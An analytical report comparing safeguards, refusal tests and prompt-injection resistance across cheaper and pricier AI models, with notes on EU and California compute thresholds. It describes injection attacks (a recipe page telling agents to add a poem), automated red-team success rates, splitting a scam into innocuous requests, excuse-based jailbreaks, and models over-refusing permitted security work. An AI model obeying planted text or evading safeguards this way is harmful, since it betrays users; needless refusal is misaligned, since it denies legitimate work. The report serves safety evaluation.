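By mid-2026, Anthropic was using a new name, "CB-1", for the threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons. The protections for CB-1 are largely those of ASL-3, and Anthropic uses both labels for Claude Opus 5.

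| Released | Model | Tier | Chemical and biological protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Upper | ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Middle | ASL-2 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Middle | ASL-3 |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | ASL-2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Middle | CB-1 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Upper | CB-1, plus limits on some biology research |
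| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Middle | CB-1 |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Small | CB-1 |

In October 2025, the cheapest Anthropic model with this class of protection cost $3 per million input tokens. A year later, the cheapest was Haiku 5.5, at $0.10. The middle tier got the protections about four months after Opus 4, and the small tier got them 17 months after Opus 4.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 explains that it is hard to say with confidence whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic had already treated Sonnet 4.6 as having crossed it, so it did the same for Sonnet 5, which was more capable. The company applied classifiers, controls on who could be exempted from them, a bug bounty, rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft. It judged the remaining risk of a catastrophe to be low but not negligible.

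Haiku 5.5 scored about as well as Sonnet 5 or better on four automated tests related to CB-1, and Anthropic gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Buyers who choose the small model to save money therefore now get a model with weapons classifiers.

The newest difference between tiers is that Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards limiting access to biology research that is useful for both medicine and weapons, while Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 do not. Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly lower than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's general index of ability (167.93 versus 169.12). But Anthropic left these safeguards off Sonnet because it estimates that Sonnet is well below Opus at the work needed to develop new weapons, and because it found that Sonnet struggled with long, open-ended research.

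These estimates are rough. Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5 puts its ability in this area at or below that of Opus 5. But the summary for Haiku 5.5 describes Haiku as "below" Opus 5 and "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5's protections depend partly on which summary is right.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When Opus 5.5's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or AI model design as risky, the system passes it to an older, less powerful model, The Straits Times reported. A classifier usually blocks the answer altogether.

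This reduces the harm from false alarms. A hospital researcher whose question about a virus sets off the classifier may get a weaker answer instead of none. An attacker gets at most the help the older model can provide, and that model can still refuse.

Rerouting risky requests to an older model works only if that model is too weak to be dangerous. This was easy to ensure when older models could do very little in biology. But a developer that keeps replacing its fallback model with a newer one will slowly increase the help that a risky request can get.

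### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI uses the levels "High" and "Critical" for dangerous capabilities. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole family (the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest model, Luna) as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Although the models share a level, OpenAI adapted the safeguards to what each one could do.

A model at this level can still be free to use. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna, both treated as High. Paying subscribers got Sol, and free users got a new default model, presumably Luna.

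In the next generation, the top model again had a higher risk rating than the others. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each stage.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the protections that followed. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, isolated its development systems more strictly and required the model to pass behavioral tests before staff could use it. It also monitors all outside use of Astra with tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. Later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which The Straits Times described as cheaper, faster versions of Astra, and covered them in an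 appendix to Astra's card.

Monitoring Astra takes significant computing power, and that kind of expense is harder to absorb on a cheap model. If a monitor cost $0.10 for every million tokens the model reads, it would add about 1% to the input price of a model sold at $8 per million tokens, but it would double the input price of GPT-6 Luna. A developer under pressure to cut prices has a reason to keep a small model's protections light, even if the developer is honest about the model's abilities.

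xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a simpler approach with Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that its ability in areas such as virology and hacking approached that of Grok 4 but remained below it. xAI did not use the gap to justify weaker protections. It kept the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it used across its products, and added standing instructions that remind the model of its safety policy. It rated the overall risk as low.

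That was a month before Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 without comparable classifiers. The comparison shows that a cheap model could have weapons filters in 2025, but not that Grok was the safer model, because filters can miss a great deal.

### Stronger abilities for verified users

Some protections now depend on the customer as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has safeguards designed to allow professional work in those fields, and customers can get it only through Anthropic's trusted access programs and a security product.

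A classifier often can't detect from a request whether the person making it has permission. For example, a security tester and a criminal might both ask an agent to break into a company's network. In a post about Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging a power plant | Block |
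| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Verified access is meant to give professionals the second group back. OpenAI has a similar plan. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra was limited to defensive work at launch, such as reviewing code for flaws, and that trusted users in a program called Daybreak would later be allowed to do more. OpenAI also makes Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as a possible high risk.

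In February 2026, Anthropic checked by hand anyone who wanted an exemption from its weapons classifiers. One large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, a government version of Claude was available to people with US security clearances, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Since November 2025, large organizations have had to request access for each employee who needs it instead of for everyone. A developer can vet a few thousand scientists this way, but vetting the millions of people who use a free model would take too long. Verified access can therefore supplement a cheap model's protections but not replace them.

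Verifying users also has weaknesses. Anyone who steals a verified user's access key gets that user's privileges, so Anthropic pays firms to look for leaked keys on criminal markets. Volunteers who maintain small programs may find it harder to get verified than a bank's security team does, even though they have fewer other ways to find flaws.

Governments can also be involved in choosing who uses a model. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default. It argued that the practice keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The objection has some merit for cybersecurity, where defenders are trying to find the same flaws before attackers do. It is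 weaker for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software update.

### Should weaker models get lighter testing?

Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Sonnet 5's chemical and biological risks, because the model was no more capable than Anthropic's best models. It did not use uplift trials or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. It also used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and a developer that releases several models a year has to choose which ones to run them on.

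Skipping expert tests on a weaker model is fairly reasonable when a stronger model has already had the full set of tests. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to come up with new ideas and made scientific errors that a non-specialist wouldn't notice. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses kept it from replacing a scarce expert. Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so testing it with experts would probably have led to the same conclusion.

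Lighter testing also does little harm when the developer applies the protections regardless. An uplift trial of Sonnet 5 might have shown whether it met CB-1, but Anthropic had already decided to treat it as if it did. Lighter testing is riskier when its result is a reason to leave protections off, as it was with ASL-3 for Haiku 4.5 and the broader limits on biology research for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic wrote in the *Risk Report* that it reserves uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it needs a thorough assessment to choose between ASL-2 and ASL-3. By that standard, Haiku 4.5 was a good candidate for an uplift trial.

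Smaller models can outperform larger ones on specific tasks. Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It then struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the result does not show that Haiku was dangerous. But a developer that relies on a model's general rank could miss a case where a smaller model is better at something more dangerous. Testing each model alone also doesn't measure what several models can do when combined for one harmful task.

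The main objection is that these tests measure what one copy of a model can do for one person and leave out how many people use it. A rough formula for the harm would be:

expected harm = users × share who intend harm × added chance of success × harm per success

Suppose one user in 100,000 intends harm. A top model with a million users raises a harmful user's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and a small model with 50 million users raises it by 1 point. The top model leads to one additional success (10 harmful users × 10%) and the small one leads to five (500 × 1%), even though a test of ability per copy would rate the small model as ten times safer.

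This objection applies much better to some harms than to others. A person planning a biological attack would look for the most useful model with weak protections, not the cheapest one. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Asking 100 questions of 5,000 tokens each and getting 2,000-token answers would cost $12 on Claude Fable 5.2 and 15 cents on Haiku 5.5, and anyone serious about such a project could afford either. Leaving a capable model without classifiers could therefore change the risk a lot, even if almost nobody used that model, while millions more ordinary Haiku users would barely affect it.

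Price and volume matter much more for fraud, spam and simple hacking, where the thresholds are of little help. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 do not cover fraud without malware, bulk web scraping or solving CAPTCHAs. Separate classifiers block some such activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has a similar gap. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and a jailbreak that takes them no further rates zero. In Anthropic's example, getting a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when the company assumes no other tool could find it. It would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. This rule makes sense for judging new abilities, but a jailbreak that let cheap agents try well-known attacks on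 many more targets might also rate zero.

Judging what a single copy can do is therefore a sensible way to decide which models need weapons classifiers, as long as the developer is cautious about close results. For crimes that depend on volume, a developer would also have to consider the number of users and the price, and none of these thresholds includes either.

### What the laws cover

Laws on advanced AI have mostly treated the amount of computing used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These rules have applied since August 2025. Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting how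 they made the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law specifies which models need a classifier or which users to verify, so companies decide this themselves.

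A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per training token. The models below are hypothetical because developers of closed models seldom publish these figures.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU threshold? | Over California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Middle | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
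| Large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The small model would need about 17 times as much training compute to reach the EU threshold. But if its developer distilled it from the large one, it could be much more capable than is usual for a model trained with that much compute. Whether it reaches the threshold then depends on which compute the law counts.

The introduction to the EU Act includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data in a model's total. If the large model generated a trillion tokens to train the small one, at two operations per parameter for each token, that would add 2 × 10^24 operations. The small model's total would then be 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold. The Act does not mention the computing used to train the large model, which would raise the total to about 12 times the threshold if it counted too.

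When a developer modifies an existing model, California counts the original training toward its threshold, so a compressed or retrained version of a large model would probably remain covered. A small model trained separately on a large model's answers probably would not be covered, although it might be just as capable. Lawmakers could close this gap by covering any model distilled from a covered one. Lowering the thresholds for everybody would be cruder, because it would also cover many harmless models.

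Laws can also use revenue as a test, as Illinois's Senate Bill 315 does. A rule based on revenue alone would cover a large company's small models as well as its big ones, so distilling a model would not exempt it. Anthropic and OpenAI each took in billions of dollars in a single quarter of 2026, so either would exceed a threshold like California's $500 million. But such a rule would miss a small firm that released a capable open-weight model, even if millions of people downloaded it. If a law applies only when a company has high revenue and its model is above a computing threshold, as California's stricter duties do, a small distilled model could still be exempt.

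The European Commission can also decide that a model below 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the criteria it must consider include the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular small model could easily pass that number, but wide reach is only one of the criteria, and the Commission would still have to decide that the model poses systemic risk.

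## Tests of whether cheaper agents refuse harmful tasks

Refusal tests measure whether a model will do something harmful when a user simply asks. Capability thresholds mostly leave out fraud, spam and simple hacking, and the main obstacle to these is often the model's training to refuse. This training matters especially for small models, because developers have put fewer other safeguards around them. According to CNA, Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity requests.

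### How a refusal test works

A tester starts with two lists of prompts. One contains requests that break the developer's rules, such as writing malware or building software that monitors someone without their consent. The other contains requests that sound risky but are allowed, such as testing a website for weaknesses. The tester gives the agent each prompt with the tools it would normally have, and repeats each prompt several times because a model's response can vary. A grader, usually another model, reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent refused.

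Grading an agent can be harder than grading a chatbot. An agent might object to writing a program, write half of it anyway, and then stop. The tester has to decide in advance whether that counts as a refusal.

The two lists give each model a refusal rate on harmful prompts and a success rate on permitted ones. The success rate falls when the model over-refuses, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. One way to combine the two is to take the share of harmful prompts the model refuses and subtract the share of permitted prompts it fails to help with. A model that refused at random would have a combined score of about zero.

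Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts used, and a perfect score may only show that the prompts were easy. When Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, the model responded safely to 99.4% of harmful requests in ordinary chat and refused every request in an older test of harmful coding tasks. But it refused only 69.4% of 49 new harmful prompts for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By February 2026, Anthropic considered the older coding test saturated, meaning that recent models all scored close to 100% and the test could no longer separate them.

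Haiku 5.5 has a similar gap. It responded safely to 99.71% of harmful chat requests when given near-final standing instructions for Anthropic's chat app, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It refused about 84% of the harmful requests in the coding test and 83% in a test of operating a computer. A good chat score is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests as an agent. The tests used different prompts, so the gap doesn't prove that giving a model tools makes it more compliant.

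### Coding agents

Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on 61 harmful prompts and 61 permitted ones, running each ten times. The agent had the usual Claude Code tools and standing instructions, but no classifiers or other safeguards to block requests. The last column below combines the two scores as described above.

| Model | Tier | Refused harmful prompts | Helped with permitted prompts | Combined score |
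|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Middle | 76.60% | 97.33% | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Middle | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Upper | 95.24% | 94.84% | 90 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Top | 96.21% | 89.16% | 85 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Top | 90.25% | 99.64% | 90 |

Sonnet 5 helped with about 8% of the harmful prompts, compared with 23% for its predecessor. But it failed to help with 8% of the permitted prompts, up from 3%.

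Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what share of the people asking mean harm. Suppose a million requests resemble the test prompts and one in a thousand is harmful. Sonnet 5 would help with about 160 fewer harmful requests than Sonnet 4.6, but it would refuse about 58,000 more legitimate ones. That second number would be much lower in real use, because most coding requests don't resemble the permitted test prompts, which Anthropic chose for being sensitive. Security professionals, however, routinely make requests like those.

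Mythos 5 did better on this trade-off. It refused almost as many harmful prompts as Sonnet 5 and helped with nearly all of the permitted ones. Greater capability may help a model work out what a request is for, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Mythos Preview was also a top model and refused more permitted requests than Sonnet 5.

The small tier had improved a lot by October 2026. In results Anthropic published that month, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful coding prompts, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, compared with 88.7%.

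Haiku 5.5's refusal rate was also close to those of much more expensive models. Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% of the harmful prompts and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. Opus 5.5, which costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku, refused only 81.0%. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the lowest refusal rate of those it compared. Opus 5.5 also had the highest success rate on permitted security work, so Anthropic may have accepted some extra compliance with harmful prompts to make the model more useful to defenders.

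### How much the instructions matter

Developers can change an agent's behavior without retraining the model. For Claude Code, Anthropic added instructions to the text the model reads before every task. It also attached a reminder to each file the agent opened, telling the agent to consider whether the file was malicious.

In October 2025, Anthropic tested three models without these additions, with an early version of them, and with a revised version. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts the model refused, then the share of permitted prompts it helped with.

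| Model | No additions | Early version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 70.00% / 81.97% | 77.14% / 59.27% | 79.92% / 66.60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% / 88.85% | 96.33% / 81.48% | 99.17% / 87.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.94% / 97.54% | 96.73% / 92.79% | 95.51% / 100.00% |

With the revised instructions, Haiku 4.5 helped with fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts, down from about 31%. The early version had made it refuse too many legitimate requests, and the revision mostly corrected this. Adding 200 tokens of such instructions would increase the cost of a 50-call job on Haiku 5.5 by about a tenth of a cent.

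Haiku 4.5 cost a third as much as Sonnet 4.5 and was no more willing to help with harmful requests, but it refused permitted ones too often. Even with the revised instructions, it failed to help with 12% of the permitted prompts, while Sonnet 4.5 helped with all of them. Haiku 3.5 did much worse. It refused a third of the permitted prompts and still helped with a fifth of the harmful ones. Instructions seem to work only when the model is capable enough to apply them.

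Anthropic revised the instructions after seeing how the models did on these tests, so the 99.17% is probably a little high. But most of the improvement lasted. In a slightly updated version of the test, run in February 2026, Haiku 4.5 with the additions refused 96.73% of the harmful prompts and helped with 86.07% of the permitted ones.

The bigger problem is that customers who build agents on Anthropic's API, its service for developers, can write the instructions themselves. A criminal would leave out the warnings and get an agent closer to the model that refused 69%. xAI puts a safety reminder at the start of every API request to Grok 4 Fast, ahead of the customer's own instructions. A company can't do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

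### Agents that operate a computer

Anthropic also tests models on 112 harmful tasks that involve operating a computer in a closed-off environment. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorized data collection, making and spreading harmful content, and abuse at scale. Some resemble the cheap, high-volume crimes discussed earlier, such as posting made-up customer testimonials across review sites, which Opus 4.6 refused to do.

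The table shows refusal rates from three of Anthropic's publications in 2026.

| Published | Small | Middle | Upper | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Haiku 4.5: 77.68% | Sonnet 4.5: 86.08% | Opus 4.6: 88.34% | |
| June | | Sonnet 5: 84.68% | Opus 4.8: 81.70% | Mythos 5: 85.71% |
| October | Haiku 5.5: 82.6% | Sonnet 5.5: 79.5% | Opus 5.5: 79.5% | Mythos 5.1: 87.5% |

In February, the cheaper models were more compliant. Haiku 4.5 complied with about 22% of the tasks, nearly twice the rate for Opus 4.6. By October, Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The top model refused the most in both June and October. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic included in the June comparison, refused 93.75% of the tasks, more than any model in the table. Anthropic published no matching score for permitted computer tasks, so some of the models with high refusal rates may be refusing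 legitimate tasks too.

Scores from different rows aren't comparable. Haiku 4.5 had a refusal rate of 77.68% in February, but Anthropic reported 58.9% in October on a test with the same number of tasks. This 19-point drop is larger than any gap between tiers in the table. Anthropic gave no reason for it in the October summary, but different tasks, a stricter grader or different model settings could have caused it.

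xAI used a public benchmark called AgentHarm, which measures how often an agent carries out malicious tasks. In September 2025, Grok 4 Fast went along with 8% of the harmful requests when it reasoned before acting and 10% when it didn't. It answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's chat test, so Grok also looked safer as a chatbot than as an agent. These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's because the tasks were different, and they describe a model that is now more than a year old.

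Anthropic's cheaper models are no longer clearly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Its small models refused harmful computer tasks less often than its larger ones in early 2026, but had roughly caught up by October. Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 differed by 18 points on the coding test and 24 on the computer test, much more than Haiku 5.5 differed from the expensive models released around the same time. A company that keeps running an old small model because it works well enough may therefore be taking a bigger risk than one that switches to a new small model. Other developers could easily have made different choices, and one score for Grok isn't enough to show whether they did.

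### Willingness and ability

A model that agrees to a harmful task may still do it badly. To measure ability separately from willingness, Anthropic gives helpful-only versions of its models a simulated social media platform and asks them to run an influence campaign. One scenario involves reducing turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and the other involves finding and inflaming divisions between groups in a country. Moderation and opposing messages on the platform make the campaign harder.

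The model attempts each scenario three times at each of three difficulty levels. Anthropic scores every attempt against 70 criteria, such as posting at realistic times for the account's stated location and adjusting content in response to engagement. The results are the average share of criteria met.

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
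| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |

Sonnet 5 was clearly weaker than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic judged that a person would have to direct many of the steps, which would keep some of the labor costs that agents might otherwise remove. But Sonnet 5 scored about nine points higher than Sonnet 4.6 in both scenarios, so models will likely need less human help over time. The test has no real audience, so a high score shows that a model can run the operation but doesn't show whether the operation would change anyone's vote.

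The fully trained versions refused these campaigns almost immediately, so the ability scores are most relevant to someone who has found a way around the refusals. This is one reason to consider a model's refusal rate and ability together.

The models differ much more in hacking ability. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. Anthropic switched off Haiku's cybersecurity safeguards to measure its offensive ability.

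The last column combines these figures with refusal rates and prices to give a rough estimate of the expected number of successes for the price of one attempt on Opus 5.5. The estimate assumes that each model agrees to hacking tasks as often as it agreed to the harmful coding prompts, and that an attempt takes the same number of tokens on every model.

| Model | Agrees to the task | Completes it | Agrees and completes | Attempts for the same money | Expected successes |
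|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 15.7% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 40 | 0.21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 14.8% | 46.1% | 6.8% | 2 | 0.14 |
| Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 67.6% | 12.8% | 1 | 0.13 |

Opus is about 25 times as likely as Haiku to succeed on a given attempt, but Haiku gets more successes for the same money. This would help an attacker with a long list of easy targets, but not someone attacking a single well-defended company, because Haiku probably completed only the easiest challenges and could fail at a hard one 40 times in a row. In normal use, safeguards around all three models would block many of these requests. Haiku's safeguards are somewhat less restrictive than those on other recent Claude models, but they still block penetration testing.

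### Small samples and direct requests

The number of runs makes these tests look more precise than they are. If a model refuses a prompt once, it will probably refuse it again, so ten runs of one prompt provide less information than one run each of ten prompts. With n prompts, r runs of each and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same prompt, the effective sample size is:

nr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

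Running 61 prompts ten times each gives 610 independent observations if the runs are independent, but only 61 if every run of a prompt has the same result. The 95% margin of error on Haiku 5.5's refusal rate of 84.3% is about 3 points in the first case and 9 in the second. So the test can't establish that Haiku 5.5 refuses more than Opus 5.5, which was 3.3 points behind. The improvement of almost 18 points over Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

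An average refusal rate also doesn't show how refusals are spread across prompts. Haiku 5.5 might refuse each harmful prompt about 84% of the time. A user who tried the same prompt ten times would then have an 82% chance of getting help at least once, and ten prompts of 10,000 tokens would cost about one cent. Or it might always refuse most of the prompts and always help with the rest, so trying again would make no difference. Limits on repeated attempts would help only with the first pattern. Developers could show which pattern applies by publishing the results for each prompt.

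Anthropic and xAI also ran these tests on their own models. Anthropic wrote the prompts for its coding test, so it decided what counted as harmful and how hard the test would be. It published unflattering results, including Opus 5.5's low refusal rate, which is some evidence against selective reporting. But outsiders can't check the grading from a few published averages.

The harmful prompts are also mostly direct requests, while a criminal has reason to invent an excuse. xAI's AgentHarm scores come from the version of the test without jailbreaks. In a separate test on elections, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was sometimes more willing than Sonnet 4.6 to accept a sympathetic explanation, such as a claim to be doing authorized security testing, though its answers in those cases offered no meaningful help with causing harm. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than before in extended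 conversations about weapons when it had no standing instructions.

A criminal can also divide the work so that no single request looks harmful. In an invoice scam, one copy of a cheap model could collect the names of a company's suppliers, another could write a polite payment reminder, and a third could add a supplier's name and a new account number. Offices do all of these things every day, so a model that refused them would be over-refusing. A developer would have to connect the requests to detect the scam, and a test that grades each prompt separately doesn't measure whether the developer can do that.

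## Tests of whether cheaper agents obey instructions planted by outsiders

Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps when the request looks harmful. But an instruction planted by an outsider can look ordinary, so the model also has to detect that the instruction didn't come from the user.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a recipe for vegetable soup and list the ingredients. At the bottom of one recipe page, the site's owner has added a line telling AI assistants to finish their answers with a poem about turnips. An agent that resists this injection lists the ingredients without adding the poem.

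The poem is harmless, but an agent that obeys this line might also obey a harmful one. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for its user, because an attacker could get the agent to send that data elsewhere.

The site's owner only has to write the line once to reach every visiting agent, and doesn't need to know who will read it. If 10,000 agents visit the page and 0.5% of them obey, 50 users get a poem. The actual number could be far from 50, since copies of the same model tend to fail together.

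### Success in one attempt and in many

Testers report the attack success rate in two ways. One figure is the share of all attempts that succeed. The other is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, where a scenario is a particular task with a place for the attacker's text. If every attempt had the same chance of success, s, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would follow the earlier formula for rare failures:

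1 − (1 − s)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time would then succeed at least once in 87% of scenarios after 200 attempts.

Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Claude Sonnet 5 can be used to check this formula. In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario, refining its attacks based on what worked. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, with 10 attempts at each scenario. The models in the table reasoned before acting and had no classifiers or other safeguards.

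| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached, according to the formula | Scenarios actually breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 99% | 29% (4 of 14) |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 100% | 50% (7 of 14) |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 81% | 29% (4 of 14) |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 46% | 18% (7 of 40) |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 100% | 58% (23 of 40) |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 59% | 20% (8 of 40) |
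| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9% | 7% (9 of 129) |
| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 98% | 63% (81 of 129) |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 97% | 55% (71 of 129) |

In the computer-use test, 63 of the 2,800 attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded. All 63 were in four of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, nearly every scenario would have had at least one.

The formula overestimates the number of breached scenarios whenever some are harder to breach than others. For example, if 10% of attempts succeed in one scenario and none succeed in another, the average success rate is 5%. The formula predicts that 200 attempts will almost certainly breach both, although the second is safe.

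An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular job. In the four scenarios where Sonnet 5 was vulnerable, about one attempt in 13 worked. A company can't easily tell whether its agent's work resembles those four scenarios or the other ten.

The number of breached scenarios is also a noisy measure. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The safeguards probably didn't make the model easier to attack, so a difference of a few scenarios between two models may be due to chance.

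Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody will notice. These obstacles protect a cheap and popular agent less, because an attacker can practice on their own copy. Running the earlier three-page reading task 200 times on Haiku 5.5 would cost 46 cents.

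### Are cheaper models easier to hijack?

When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it tested the model against planted instructions in three settings. In the first, the agent operated a virtual computer, and the instructions were in files and on websites. In the second, they were in simulated emails, chat messages and shared documents. In the third, they were in material the agent read while using a command line. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted, according to Anthropic.

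| Setting | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, no classifiers | Not tested | 72.2% | 74.3% | 78.0% |
| Computer use, with classifiers | Not tested | 92.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Email, chat and documents | 95.5% | 92.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Command line | 91.6% | 93.4% | 90.6% | 96.0% |

Without classifiers, Haiku 4.5 was the most vulnerable of the three models to attacks during computer use. Attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time against Haiku, compared with 22.0% against the more expensive Sonnet 4.5. With classifiers, Haiku was less vulnerable than Sonnet, with success rates of 7.6% and 17.4% respectively.

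The classifiers removed about 73% of the successful attacks on Haiku but only 21% of those on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic didn't explain the difference. It may have tested Haiku with a newer version of the classifiers, in which case the result isn't evidence that small models are easier to protect. The result still shows that a cheap model with good safeguards can be safer than a more expensive one with worse safeguards.

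Haiku 3.5, the oldest and least capable of the four models, was the best at resisting planted instructions in the email setting. This may be because a weak model sometimes fails to understand or carry out the attacker's instructions, just as it sometimes fails with its user's. If so, this resistance could disappear as small models improve, unless developers also train them to ignore planted text.

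By June 2026, cheaper Claude models were often more resistant to planted instructions than more expensive ones. Sonnet 5, from the middle tier, did better than the larger Opus 4.8 in all three of the June tests. In the browser test, Sonnet 5 obeyed 0.93% of the planted instructions, compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5, a top model, and 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, the previous middle model. Such a large drop within the middle tier suggests that training matters much more than size. However, Shade had developed its coding attacks on earlier models, so Sonnet 5's score in that test may slightly overstate its resistance.

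Anthropic's small tier seems to have improved as well. Help Net Security reported that Haiku 5.5 had become much better at ignoring hidden commands.

Safeguards closed most of the gap between tiers in the browser test. With them, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and one in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8. Anthropic was adding these safeguards to its own browser products. A company that builds a browser agent on one of these models can't assume that the agent has them, and it may perform more like the versions tested without safeguards.

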